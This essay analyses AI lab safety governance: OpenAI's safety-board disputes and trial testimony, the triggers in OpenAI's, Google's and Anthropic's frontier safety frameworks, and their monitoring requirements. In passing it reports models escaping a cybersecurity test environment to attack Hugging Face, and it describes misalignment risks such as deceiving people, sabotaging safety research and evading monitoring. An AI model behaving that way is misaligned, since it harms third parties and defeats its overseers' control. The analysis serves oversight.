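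Mowshowitz takes the damage more seriously. He argues that conversations with "Sydney", as the Bing chatbot sometimes called itself, entered the data used to train later models and so plausibly affected all of them. But Microsoft released the chatbot much more widely in February 2023, and most of the published conversations date from then, so the Indian test can have contributed only a small part of any such effect.

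### An exemption that the lawyer did not recognise

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, described the best-documented episode in a video deposition that lawyers played in court on 6 May 2026 (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No."

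Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found his account did not match Altman's. In Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's reporting, the company's head lawyer denied having said what Altman attributed to him. Murati then had the safety board review the model anyway, "to be safe". Hagey identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

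A claim of this kind can keep a model out of review without any argument about safety. Most engineers cannot judge a legal ruling, and many would accept one that the chief executive passed on. Murati was senior enough to question the head lawyer directly and to send the model for review whatever the answer. A project manager three levels down might have done neither, and the model would then have skipped review on Altman's word, even though the legal department had made no such decision.

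Murati's testimony shows that Kwon and Altman gave different accounts, but it doesn't establish what the rules required. Even if Kwon never said that GPT-4 Turbo was exempt, he did not necessarily say that it had to be reviewed. Murati's phrase "to be safe" suggests that she was not certain. Mowshowitz, who is severe on Altman elsewhere, writes that leaving GPT-4 Turbo out of the process was "not crazy" and that the offence was misreporting the lawyer's opinion. Whether an upgrade counts as a new model is an ordinary screening question with two defensible answers, but Altman presented it as settled by attributing an answer to the lawyers.

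Steven Molo, a lawyer for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, questioned David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion on Molo's assumption and had no knowledge of the facts, whereas Murati was describing what she had done herself. If Murati and Molo meant the same model, the better evidence is that it was reviewed, and that the false exemption failed because she checked it. Some accounts of the trial nevertheless give the impression that GPT-4 Turbo was released without a review.

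### How far the evidence goes

Murati testified under oath about her own conversations, so she risked prosecution if she lied. But her testimony and Hagey's book may not be independent sources. Before the firing, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent other directors a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Mowshowitz reports that Sutskever's examples rested largely on screenshots from Murati's Slack, the company's messaging service, and he presumes that she was also a source for Hagey. Much of what the public knows about the third episode may therefore come from Murati alone. The main independent support is Kwon's reported denial.

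Other testimony is consistent with this account but adds no facts about the safety board. Murati said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. She also criticised how the directors handled the firing and wanted Altman back, which makes her testimony harder to dismiss as hostility towards him.

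Altman answered in general terms. He testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and that he felt bad about "misunderstandings" with the directors (Lopatto and Field, 2026). On cross-examination he accepted that he had at times in his life not told the truth (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). These answers do not explain why he thought that the legal department had ruled on the model or that the safety board had approved three enhancements.

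A misunderstanding could account for any one of the episodes. Altman might have taken a lawyer's offhand remark for a ruling, for example. That explanation becomes less plausible as the number of episodes grows, but the directors did not test it before they fired him. Under questioning, Toner agreed that they had not let Altman or Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, give their side (Field and Lopatto, 2026). Whether Altman lied or was mistaken matters less for the safety review than for his reputation, since a sincere mistake about an exemption can keep a model from the reviewers as effectively as a lie.

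OpenAI's lawyers disputed the importance of the witnesses' testimony more than its accuracy. They got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company, xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI also argued Musk was suing mainly to undermine a competitor. Both points may be right, but they don't address what happened in India or what Altman told Murati.

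After Altman's return, the new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's conclusion that the former directors had fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that his conduct did not require his removal. It gave its findings orally and wrote no report, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the *New Yorker* article.

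OpenAI's announcement addresses the directors' reasons for firing Altman, but not whether he had misreported the safety board's approvals. It therefore does not clear him on safety, though it is sometimes read that way. The two subjects overlap, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive who gives them wrong information about a safety review, even if they do not think any particular product is dangerous. Without a written report, outsiders cannot tell whether WilmerHale examined the three episodes or what it concluded about them.

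Sworn evidence on the safety board exists only because of the trial. Such evidence is rare, since few safety reviews involve a company with a billionaire competitor willing to pay for a lawsuit. Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had abandoned its charitable purpose and enriched themselves. In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's firing (Eslinger, 2025, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*).

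In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The verdict addressed his claims about the charity. It did not determine whether Altman had lied to Murati, whether the three enhancements needed approval or whether Microsoft had broken an agreement in India. Jurors could have believed all of Murati's evidence and still found against Musk. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had told the lawyers at the start, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

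### What the directors could see

OpenAI's directors had more formal power than Axon's advisers, since they could fire the chief executive. But they relied on him to tell them what the company was doing. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, a director who was close to Musk, recalled that the whole board had expressed extreme concern about the lack of notice.

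Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that the nonprofit's control of the company worked only if its leaders kept the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Directors with such doubts need a second source, because they would have the same reason to doubt his answers to further questions. OpenAI's directors got other information from Toner's check, a conversation in a hallway and Murati's complaints to colleagues, not from routine reports by the safety board.

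If the safety board had sent the directors a monthly list of its approvals, anyone who compared the list with Altman's briefing would have seen one enhancement on it instead of three. The list would not have revealed the Indian test, because nobody had submitted it, and the list would have looked the same if no test had taken place. To notice the test, the directors would have needed a second list, of every model in use outside the two companies, from people who did not report to Altman. Microsoft would have had to supply part of that list.

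If the rules had required the legal department to put each exemption in writing and send a copy to the safety board, Murati could easily have checked Altman's claim of an exemption without relying on Kwon's memory. But a written exemption, like Edison's records at San Onofre, would only have shown who made the decision and why, and the directors would still have had to read it in time to object.

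Employees could have filled some of the gap. One did, but only because they happened to meet a director in the hallway and chose to speak. Axon's board had an ombudsperson for this purpose. A permanent channel between OpenAI's staff and its directors would have made the discovery depend less on luck, though it would have done little about a release that only Microsoft's staff knew of.

The directors' strongest remedy was to dismiss the chief executive, which was too severe for most of these problems, such as a single missing approval. Complaints therefore accumulated until the directors dismissed Altman over all of them at once. Most of the staff then threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, the directors who knew most about the three episodes, lost their seats.

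OpenAI has since created a Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to its leadership, and a committee of directors that oversees major model releases (OpenAI, 2025). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist on the committee, testified at the trial that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models" (Lopatto, 2026).

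## Which releases count as covered at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Microsoft never published the thresholds for sending a model to their joint safety board. OpenAI did publish the rules for its newer Safety Advisory Group in its frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), so outsiders can compare a release with those rules.

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, soon after Altman's return. It defined four categories of risk and put the board of directors at the top of the hierarchy, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. It also called for new tests whenever a model's effective computation more than doubled, which made testing nearly automatic. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, doesn't specify a compute multiple. In August 2026 OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that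 it would revise the framework again. It was still applying the 2025 thresholds in September, and the posts listed on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no new version.

### The coverage rule

OpenAI's framework tracks three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development for one that reaches Critical.

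A new or updated deployment comes under the framework if it has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. That report lists the ways a deployment could cause severe harm and the protections against each. OpenAI gives four examples of what it covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company;
- an agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use it;
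- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further or publishing its weights, if the earlier reports no longer fit;
- an incremental update, or a smaller model distilled from a larger one, with an unexpectedly significant gain in capability.

GPT-4 Turbo, whose status people at OpenAI disputed in 2023, would probably have counted as a frontier model under this rule. Smaller updates are harder to classify because the fourth example is circular. Someone has to test an update to discover an unexpected gain in capability, but the framework guarantees tests only for covered models. According to a footnote, a model derived from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain.

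OpenAI releases models often, so this is a sensible way to save work if small updates rarely add dangerous abilities. But the framework also provides for "scalable evaluations", automated tests meant for frequent releases. Running those on every update would remove the circularity with modest extra work.

A release can also go without a new review because an existing Safeguards Report already addresses its risks. OpenAI expects that most deployments may need few new safeguards. As with Meta's reusable requirements, someone must judge whether the earlier report still fits the new product. In September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix on its always-on agents, called dots, to the published safety report for GPT-6 Astra, the model that powers them. OpenAI (2026) described them as "built on existing model and agent capabilities". It is unclear from the appendix whether dots counted as a separate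 covered deployment. An assistant that runs all day may pose risks that the same model doesn't pose when answering single questions.

### The Safety Advisory Group and the people above it

When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final ruling. The group therefore controls its own agenda in doubtful cases, a power that Axon's principles did not guarantee its ethics board. But someone else must first notice the doubt and bring it to the group. A product manager who is sure that an update is minor will see nothing to report, and the framework does not assign anyone to check that judgment. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports the group receives and the decisions it makes, but the framework does not mention any record of releases that never reached the group.

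For each covered model, the group receives a Capabilities Report with the results of the automated tests. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also assesses the Safeguards Report. It can then recommend release, more testing or stronger protection.

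The quality of these reports depends on the people who run the tests. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the company and the newspaper agree that different senior staff are responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin had concluded that no single team now had an overview of the risks. The Safety Advisory Group reviews all three tracked abilities, so it could provide that overview, but only from what the separate leaders send it.

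The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The same person makes the final decision on release and can reject the group's advice. The framework states that leadership can decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". A launch can therefore go ahead even if the group has not answered a referral.

OpenAI's directors rank above its chief executive, and their Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from management, which amounts to a call-in power. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Under terms OpenAI settled with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if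 the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

On paper, the directors can stop a model whether or not anyone counted it as covered, provided they hear about it. Under the framework, the committee gets "visibility into processes", which need not include a list of the releases that staff judged outside the rules. OpenAI has described the committee's work as oversight of "major model releases" without saying who decides which releases are major. According to Kolter's testimony, the committee requested two delays, so it learned of at least some models in time to act.

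OpenAI must also consider at set intervals whether some models need a new assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document published in May 2026, explains how the company meets new legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). For its most capable models subject to European law, OpenAI must decide every six months whether to update the safety report. It may decline if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable one within a month.

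### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a *system card*, the safety report that usually accompanies its models. The company said GPT-4.1 outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly programming tests. A spokesperson said the model "is not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April, so the dispute began under the first version.

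Researchers accused OpenAI of lowering its standards of transparency. The company gave a fuller reason when GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT in May. According to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, OpenAI said the model introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) or ways of interacting with it, and was no more intelligent than o3, which the company had released with a system card.

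This argument is reasonable, because a weaker model will probably pass the tests for dangerous abilities that a stronger one has passed. But a model can be weaker overall and better at one task, and GPT-4.1's gains were in programming, which matters for cyberattacks. OpenAI also didn't release o3 and its system card until two days after GPT-4.1, so when GPT-4.1 launched, nobody outside the company could examine the model that was supposed to make a separate report unnecessary.

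OpenAI's statement was about publishing a document, not about whether anyone had reviewed the model. The current framework has different triggers for review and publication. A deployment goes to the Safety Advisory Group if there is a "plausible chance" of reaching a new threshold, but OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments". The framework does not define "major" or specify who decides. A release could therefore go through the whole internal process without OpenAI publishing any results.

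There is some evidence that OpenAI tested GPT-4.1. VentureBeat reported safety scores for it, including 0.96 on human-written jailbreak prompts (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) and 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of the same weakness. The scores appeared a month after the launch and measure how well the model resists misuse, whereas the framework's thresholds concern how much it could help someone who got past its refusals. The scores make it implausible that OpenAI did no safety work on GPT-4.1, but they don't show whether the Safety Advisory Group ever received a report on it.

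OpenAI's staff could find out more easily than readers of the published reports whether a release counted as covered. Under the 2025 framework, employees may request a summary of a model's test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations. An employee who asked for the summary and learned that none existed could raise the matter before the next release.

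### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed clause

The later dispute concerned a model that OpenAI had clearly reviewed. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming agent, and wrote in its system card that this was its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold.

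In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without some of those safeguards. The allegedly missing safeguards were those against misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group also alleged that OpenAI had violated California's new AI safety law, SB 53.

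OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). The company said a model needed these protections only if it had both high cyber capability and *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI had explained this in the system card for the same model.

For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the framework's table of requirements lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", described in Appendix C.2, for "large-scale internal deployment". The safeguards column attaches no autonomy condition to this requirement, but the neighbouring column on risks includes one. That column first describes criminals using a model to scale up attacks, then introduces another danger with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".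 A model with both abilities might get around OpenAI's monitoring and so weaken its control over every other risk.

The Midas Project reads the requirement literally, so a High rating is enough to trigger it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review written when the 2025 version was new, gives the same interpretation and treats cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards of this kind. Anyone drafting an exception for models without autonomy would normally put it next to the requirement.

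OpenAI can point to the purpose of the safeguards, which the table pairs with risks. The only risk in that row from the model's own conduct involves autonomy, and a model that cannot act for long on its own would pose little of that danger. The company also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no long-range autonomy in indirect tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had agreed. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

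Appendix C.2 weakens OpenAI's case. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of several kinds of evidence that a company could use to meet the misalignment standard, which would be odd if lack of autonomy already cancelled the whole requirement. On the plain reading, OpenAI could have released the same model without an exemption by showing in a Safeguards Report that the model lacked autonomy.

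The two readings therefore differ mainly when nobody is sure whether a model has autonomy. If the requirement applies to every model rated High, OpenAI has to either show that the model lacks autonomy or add protections. If it applies only to models that are rated High and also have autonomy, the company can leave the protections out until someone finds autonomy, which weak tests are less likely to do. OpenAI chose the cautious option when it was unsure about the cyber threshold, but it did not do the same for autonomy.

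The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, but a breach also depends on how widely OpenAI used the model internally. The line applies to "large-scale internal deployment", so releasing the model to customers would not trigger it. OpenAI said its engineers had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to help build the model, which makes wide internal use likely but doesn't prove its scale.

Whichever reading of the clause is right, OpenAI wrote it, applied it and announced its interpretation in the document that accompanied the release. A company that finds its own rule ambiguous could clarify it before knowing which model will benefit, because a clarification made at launch is hard to distinguish from an exemption.

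### Risks that arrive before a release

A rule that applies to deployments can also miss what happens during testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack did not depend on a decision to release a model. The framework requires security controls for models at the High threshold. It also covers models in development if forecasts suggest that they could pose a severe risk before release, but OpenAI makes those forecasts and picks a suitable checkpoint for review.

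After the attack, OpenAI tightened its research rules to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This requirement doesn't depend on a finding of autonomy, so it avoids the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. Someone still has to rank a new model against Sol, but that is easier than judging whether a model could run a cyberattack alone.

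OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026 it determined that its model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) without having published the expected update.

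OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. Whether this complied with the halt rule depends on when a model that "may" be Critical counts as Critical, and on whether the new research controls count as the missing standards. The framework doesn't say what form those standards must take. OpenAI accepted costly delays and disclosed them, which the framework's text alone can't guarantee. By the time it released Astra later in September, it had assessed the model, specified the safeguards and found them sufficient.

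OpenAI has since proposed moving the trigger for a review from a model's release to its training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework for this. Such a rule would depend on which runs count as "frontier", the word at issue over GPT-4.1.

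### Google's "experimental" model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025. It did not publish a *model card*, its equivalent of a system card, until about three weeks later. Google said that the release was "experimental", a way to gather feedback and improve the model, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It also said that it had tested the model for safety before the release.

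Google published the card before general availability, which was consistent with its explanation. But the label described how finished the product was, not whether people were exposed to it. Within days of the launch, anyone with a free account could use the model in the Gemini app. Axon similarly described its face-recognition trial in Edmonton as "early-stage field research", although the trial also exposed people to the product.

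In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking a promise it made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google and other companies had promised to be open about their models' capabilities and risks, and about outsiders' role in testing them. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish its evaluations on a set timetable. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks.

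The letter makes a good case about publication. Readers need to know whether a model is dangerous when people start using it, and the Seoul promise would mean little if a company could postpone it through its choice of label for a release. The delay in publishing is much weaker evidence about internal review, because a team can finish its tests in March and write them up in April. The first model card did little to clarify whether a review had taken place, since it did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

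Version 2.0 of Google's framework, in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, required that before the "general availability" of a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability, a Google governance body accept its safety case. An experimental release could therefore have reached the public before that approval. Google later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any such level, so this gap made no difference in its case.

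Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) was listed as the newest in July 2026. It added a section on governance. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Google decides what to review and whether the result is good enough. Google DeepMind says it involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", but apart from legal requirements, Google decides what is appropriate. Google DeepMind also says it looks for dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life. If it does so consistently, the tests will not depend on whether Google markets a release as experimental.

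## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from fixed multiples to the company's judgment

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its first frontier safety framework in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's. That version left less to the company's judgment than OpenAI's and Google's current rules do. It required Anthropic to test a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in its "effective compute" and every three months. Later versions replaced most of these fixed requirements with decisions by the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the text of version 3.4, in force since 8 July, and a log of earlier changes. Anthropic (2026) still listed 3.4 as the newest version on 2 December.

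### Every fourfold increase and every three months

*Effective compute* combines the amount of computation used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. If a company doubles the computation, and better methods double what it gets from each unit, effective compute rises fourfold, which is enough to reach the trigger. The company has records of the computation it used, but it has to estimate the gain in efficiency. The trigger therefore wasn't fully automatic, though it left much less room for disagreement than a word like "substantial".

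The three-month rule covered improvements that need little new compute, such as training a finished model a little further or giving it better tools. A rule based only on compute could miss these improvements.

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its latest round of tests had finished three days late. According to Anthropic (2026), a running log of the policy's updates, the company's teams had used the time to get better at drawing out what the models could do. Version 2.0 of the policy, published the same day, extended the interval between tests to six months. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

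The three-day delay probably did no harm, but anyone could establish the breach from the dates, without first deciding how capable the model was. The other lapses Anthropic disclosed were harder to spot and potentially more serious. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts, and a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. In one field, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

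The lapses support Anthropic's case for fewer, better rounds, since the same staff can spend twice as long on each round if they do two a year instead of four. But a model can then improve for up to six months between rounds, unless a fourfold increase in compute triggers the next one sooner.

Version 2.0 loosened other triggers too. The original policy had named tests in advance. The new one let Anthropic choose whatever tests it thought best, but it had to argue that a model was far enough from each dangerous level. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board of directors to approve them beforehand. It also downgraded one threshold, for models able to survive and copy themselves without human help, to a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing but would no longer automatically require stricter safeguards, because Anthropic had concluded that abilities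 at that level did not need them.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the threshold that was hard to rule out

By early 2026 Anthropic was having trouble applying its threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had dealt with them. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that such a capability was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

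Anthropic had prepared for this when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, by promising a sabotage risk report on every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. The policy's own trigger would not have required that report, because the model was ruled to be below the threshold.

Anthropic still applied the new trigger itself, because it decided which models "clearly" exceeded Opus 4.5. But staff can compare two models by giving them the same tests, whereas judging whether a model could do a junior researcher's whole job requires them to imagine it doing work it has never done. A mistake would also have milder consequences, because readers would still have an analysis of the danger if Anthropic was wrong about the research threshold. OpenAI used a similar comparison later that year, when it required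 monitoring for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Until then it had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others and, separately, more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

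Anthropic bases this on a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It also found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid" and preferred to specify what a developer must be able to argue about its safety.

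These are reasonable arguments for flexibility about how to carry out a review and what to do afterwards, but much weaker ones for flexibility about when to hold it. The best test of a model's knowledge of virology may change every few months, but a fixed rule can still require the best available test after each fourfold increase in compute. A company can also fix a date for testing without committing to pause if its competitors don't. The three-month rule already allowed for compute being a crude guide to danger, which would otherwise be a better reason for dropping the multiple.

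Anthropic concedes that its approach lets developers differ widely about what counts as a good risk assessment. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must provide an assessment and whether it is adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic created the Trust, a body of outside trustees, to help keep the company to its public mission. The policy changed four times between April and July 2026.

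### What version 3.4 requires

The current policy centres on the *Risk Report*, a public document in which Anthropic assesses its models' dangers, describes its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The policy's main clauses have quite different triggers.

| Clause | What sets it off | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report | Three to six months have passed since the last one | Automatic |
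| Include a public model in the report | The model is in public use on the report's coverage date | Automatic |
| Include an internal model | Anthropic determines that its risks significantly exceed those already reported | Self-applied, with a fixed minimum |
| Publish an extra analysis of a public model | Anthropic determines that it is "significantly more capable" than every model it has publicly analysed | Self-applied |
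| Publish an extra analysis of an internal model | Anthropic determines that its risks significantly exceed those already analysed, which starts a 30-day limit | Self-applied |
| Approval by the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic has drafted a Risk Report | Automatic |
| Approval by the board and the Trust | The case for going ahead rests largely on competitors' risk | Self-applied |
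| Mandatory external review | Anthropic concludes that a model crosses the automated-research threshold, and the report is significantly redacted | Self-applied |
| External review on request | The Trust asks for one | Call-in |
| Outside check that Anthropic followed its procedures | About a year has passed | Automatic |

Only the regular report, its coverage of public models and the yearly check depend largely on the calendar, and a release does not have to wait for any of them. Suppose Anthropic sets a coverage date of 1 March, releases a slightly better model on 2 March and publishes the report on 31 March, the latest day allowed. The next report may come as late as 30 September, so customers could use the model for nearly seven months before a Risk Report covers it, though it may well have a system card by then.

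The extra analyses are meant to cover such gaps for the models that matter most. The policy attaches no number to "significantly more capable", so Anthropic decides when an improvement is large enough. Usefully, the baseline for comparison is the set of models whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public. If the company released five small improvements without an analysis, it would have to compare the fifth with the last model it had analysed, so small improvements could not go unanalysed indefinitely.

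For internal models, the 30 days run from the determination that a model poses significantly greater risks, not from the day the model goes into use. If staff start using a model on 1 March and reach that conclusion on 1 May, the analysis is due on 31 May. If they never reach it, no deadline applies. Whether the model appears in the next regular report depends on the same judgment, although Anthropic has required itself to include any internal model it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

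The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a Risk Report is adequate and on any release plans that follow from it. The board and the Trust receive the report afterwards, along with the internal criticism of it. They need to approve it only if a *marginal risk* argument plays a "major role" in the decision. This is the argument that Anthropic's model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous.

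Taking that argument to the directors makes sense because it could justify almost any release if the industry were reckless enough. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role is major. Questions of interpretation fall to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose approval would otherwise be enough. An executive who expected the Trust to object would have reason to argue instead that the risk was low in absolute terms. The directors could at least use the documents to dispute this, whereas OpenAI's directors had only Altman's account of what the safety board had approved.

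Employees can dispute it too. At least 200 of them receive the report without redactions, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive outside that officer's chain of command. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. This is a much better way to raise concerns than a chance meeting in a hallway, though it works best for breaches of clear rules. If an employee thinks a model is "significantly more capable" and the officer disagrees, that may not be a breach.

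### When outsiders must review a Risk Report

Anthropic promises to work towards regular external review, but the policy requires it only if Anthropic concludes that a model in the report crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version is also "significantly redacted". This means that the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions.

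The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare that the second condition holds, so an executive could not avoid outside reviewers by insisting that the redactions were minor. But this safeguard applies only after Anthropic concludes that the first condition holds, and the policy does not let the Trust declare that a model has crossed the threshold.

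Since version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, the Trust has been able to bypass both conditions by requesting an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. Its trustees must also approve the reviewers. The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. This gives the Trust a true call-in power over reports but not over launches, because nothing in the clause requires a release to wait for the review. Anthropic says it may later require the external review to finish before the board and the Trust consider the report.

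In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock market prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the Trust will be much of a check on safety. He describes it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trustees can still ask for a review, which is a much smaller step than opposing the founders over a release. But that power rests on a policy that the board can amend after only consulting the Trust, so the trustees could lose it without agreeing to the change.

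Outsiders reviewed part of the August 2026 Risk Report, although Anthropic had not then designated any of its models as past the research threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but did neither. The policy's own procedure gives the company no veto and restricts reviewers only from disclosing confidential information, so this review was probably voluntary on Anthropic's part.

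### A threshold of two and an estimate of 1.97

Anthropic can meet the research threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", in which Anthropic observes or expects AI progress that is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate seen without that help. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

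Doubling here means two years' progress in one. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, the doubled rate is 81-fold (nine times nine). The number resembles the earlier fixed multiples, but it depends on an estimate because nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without AI.

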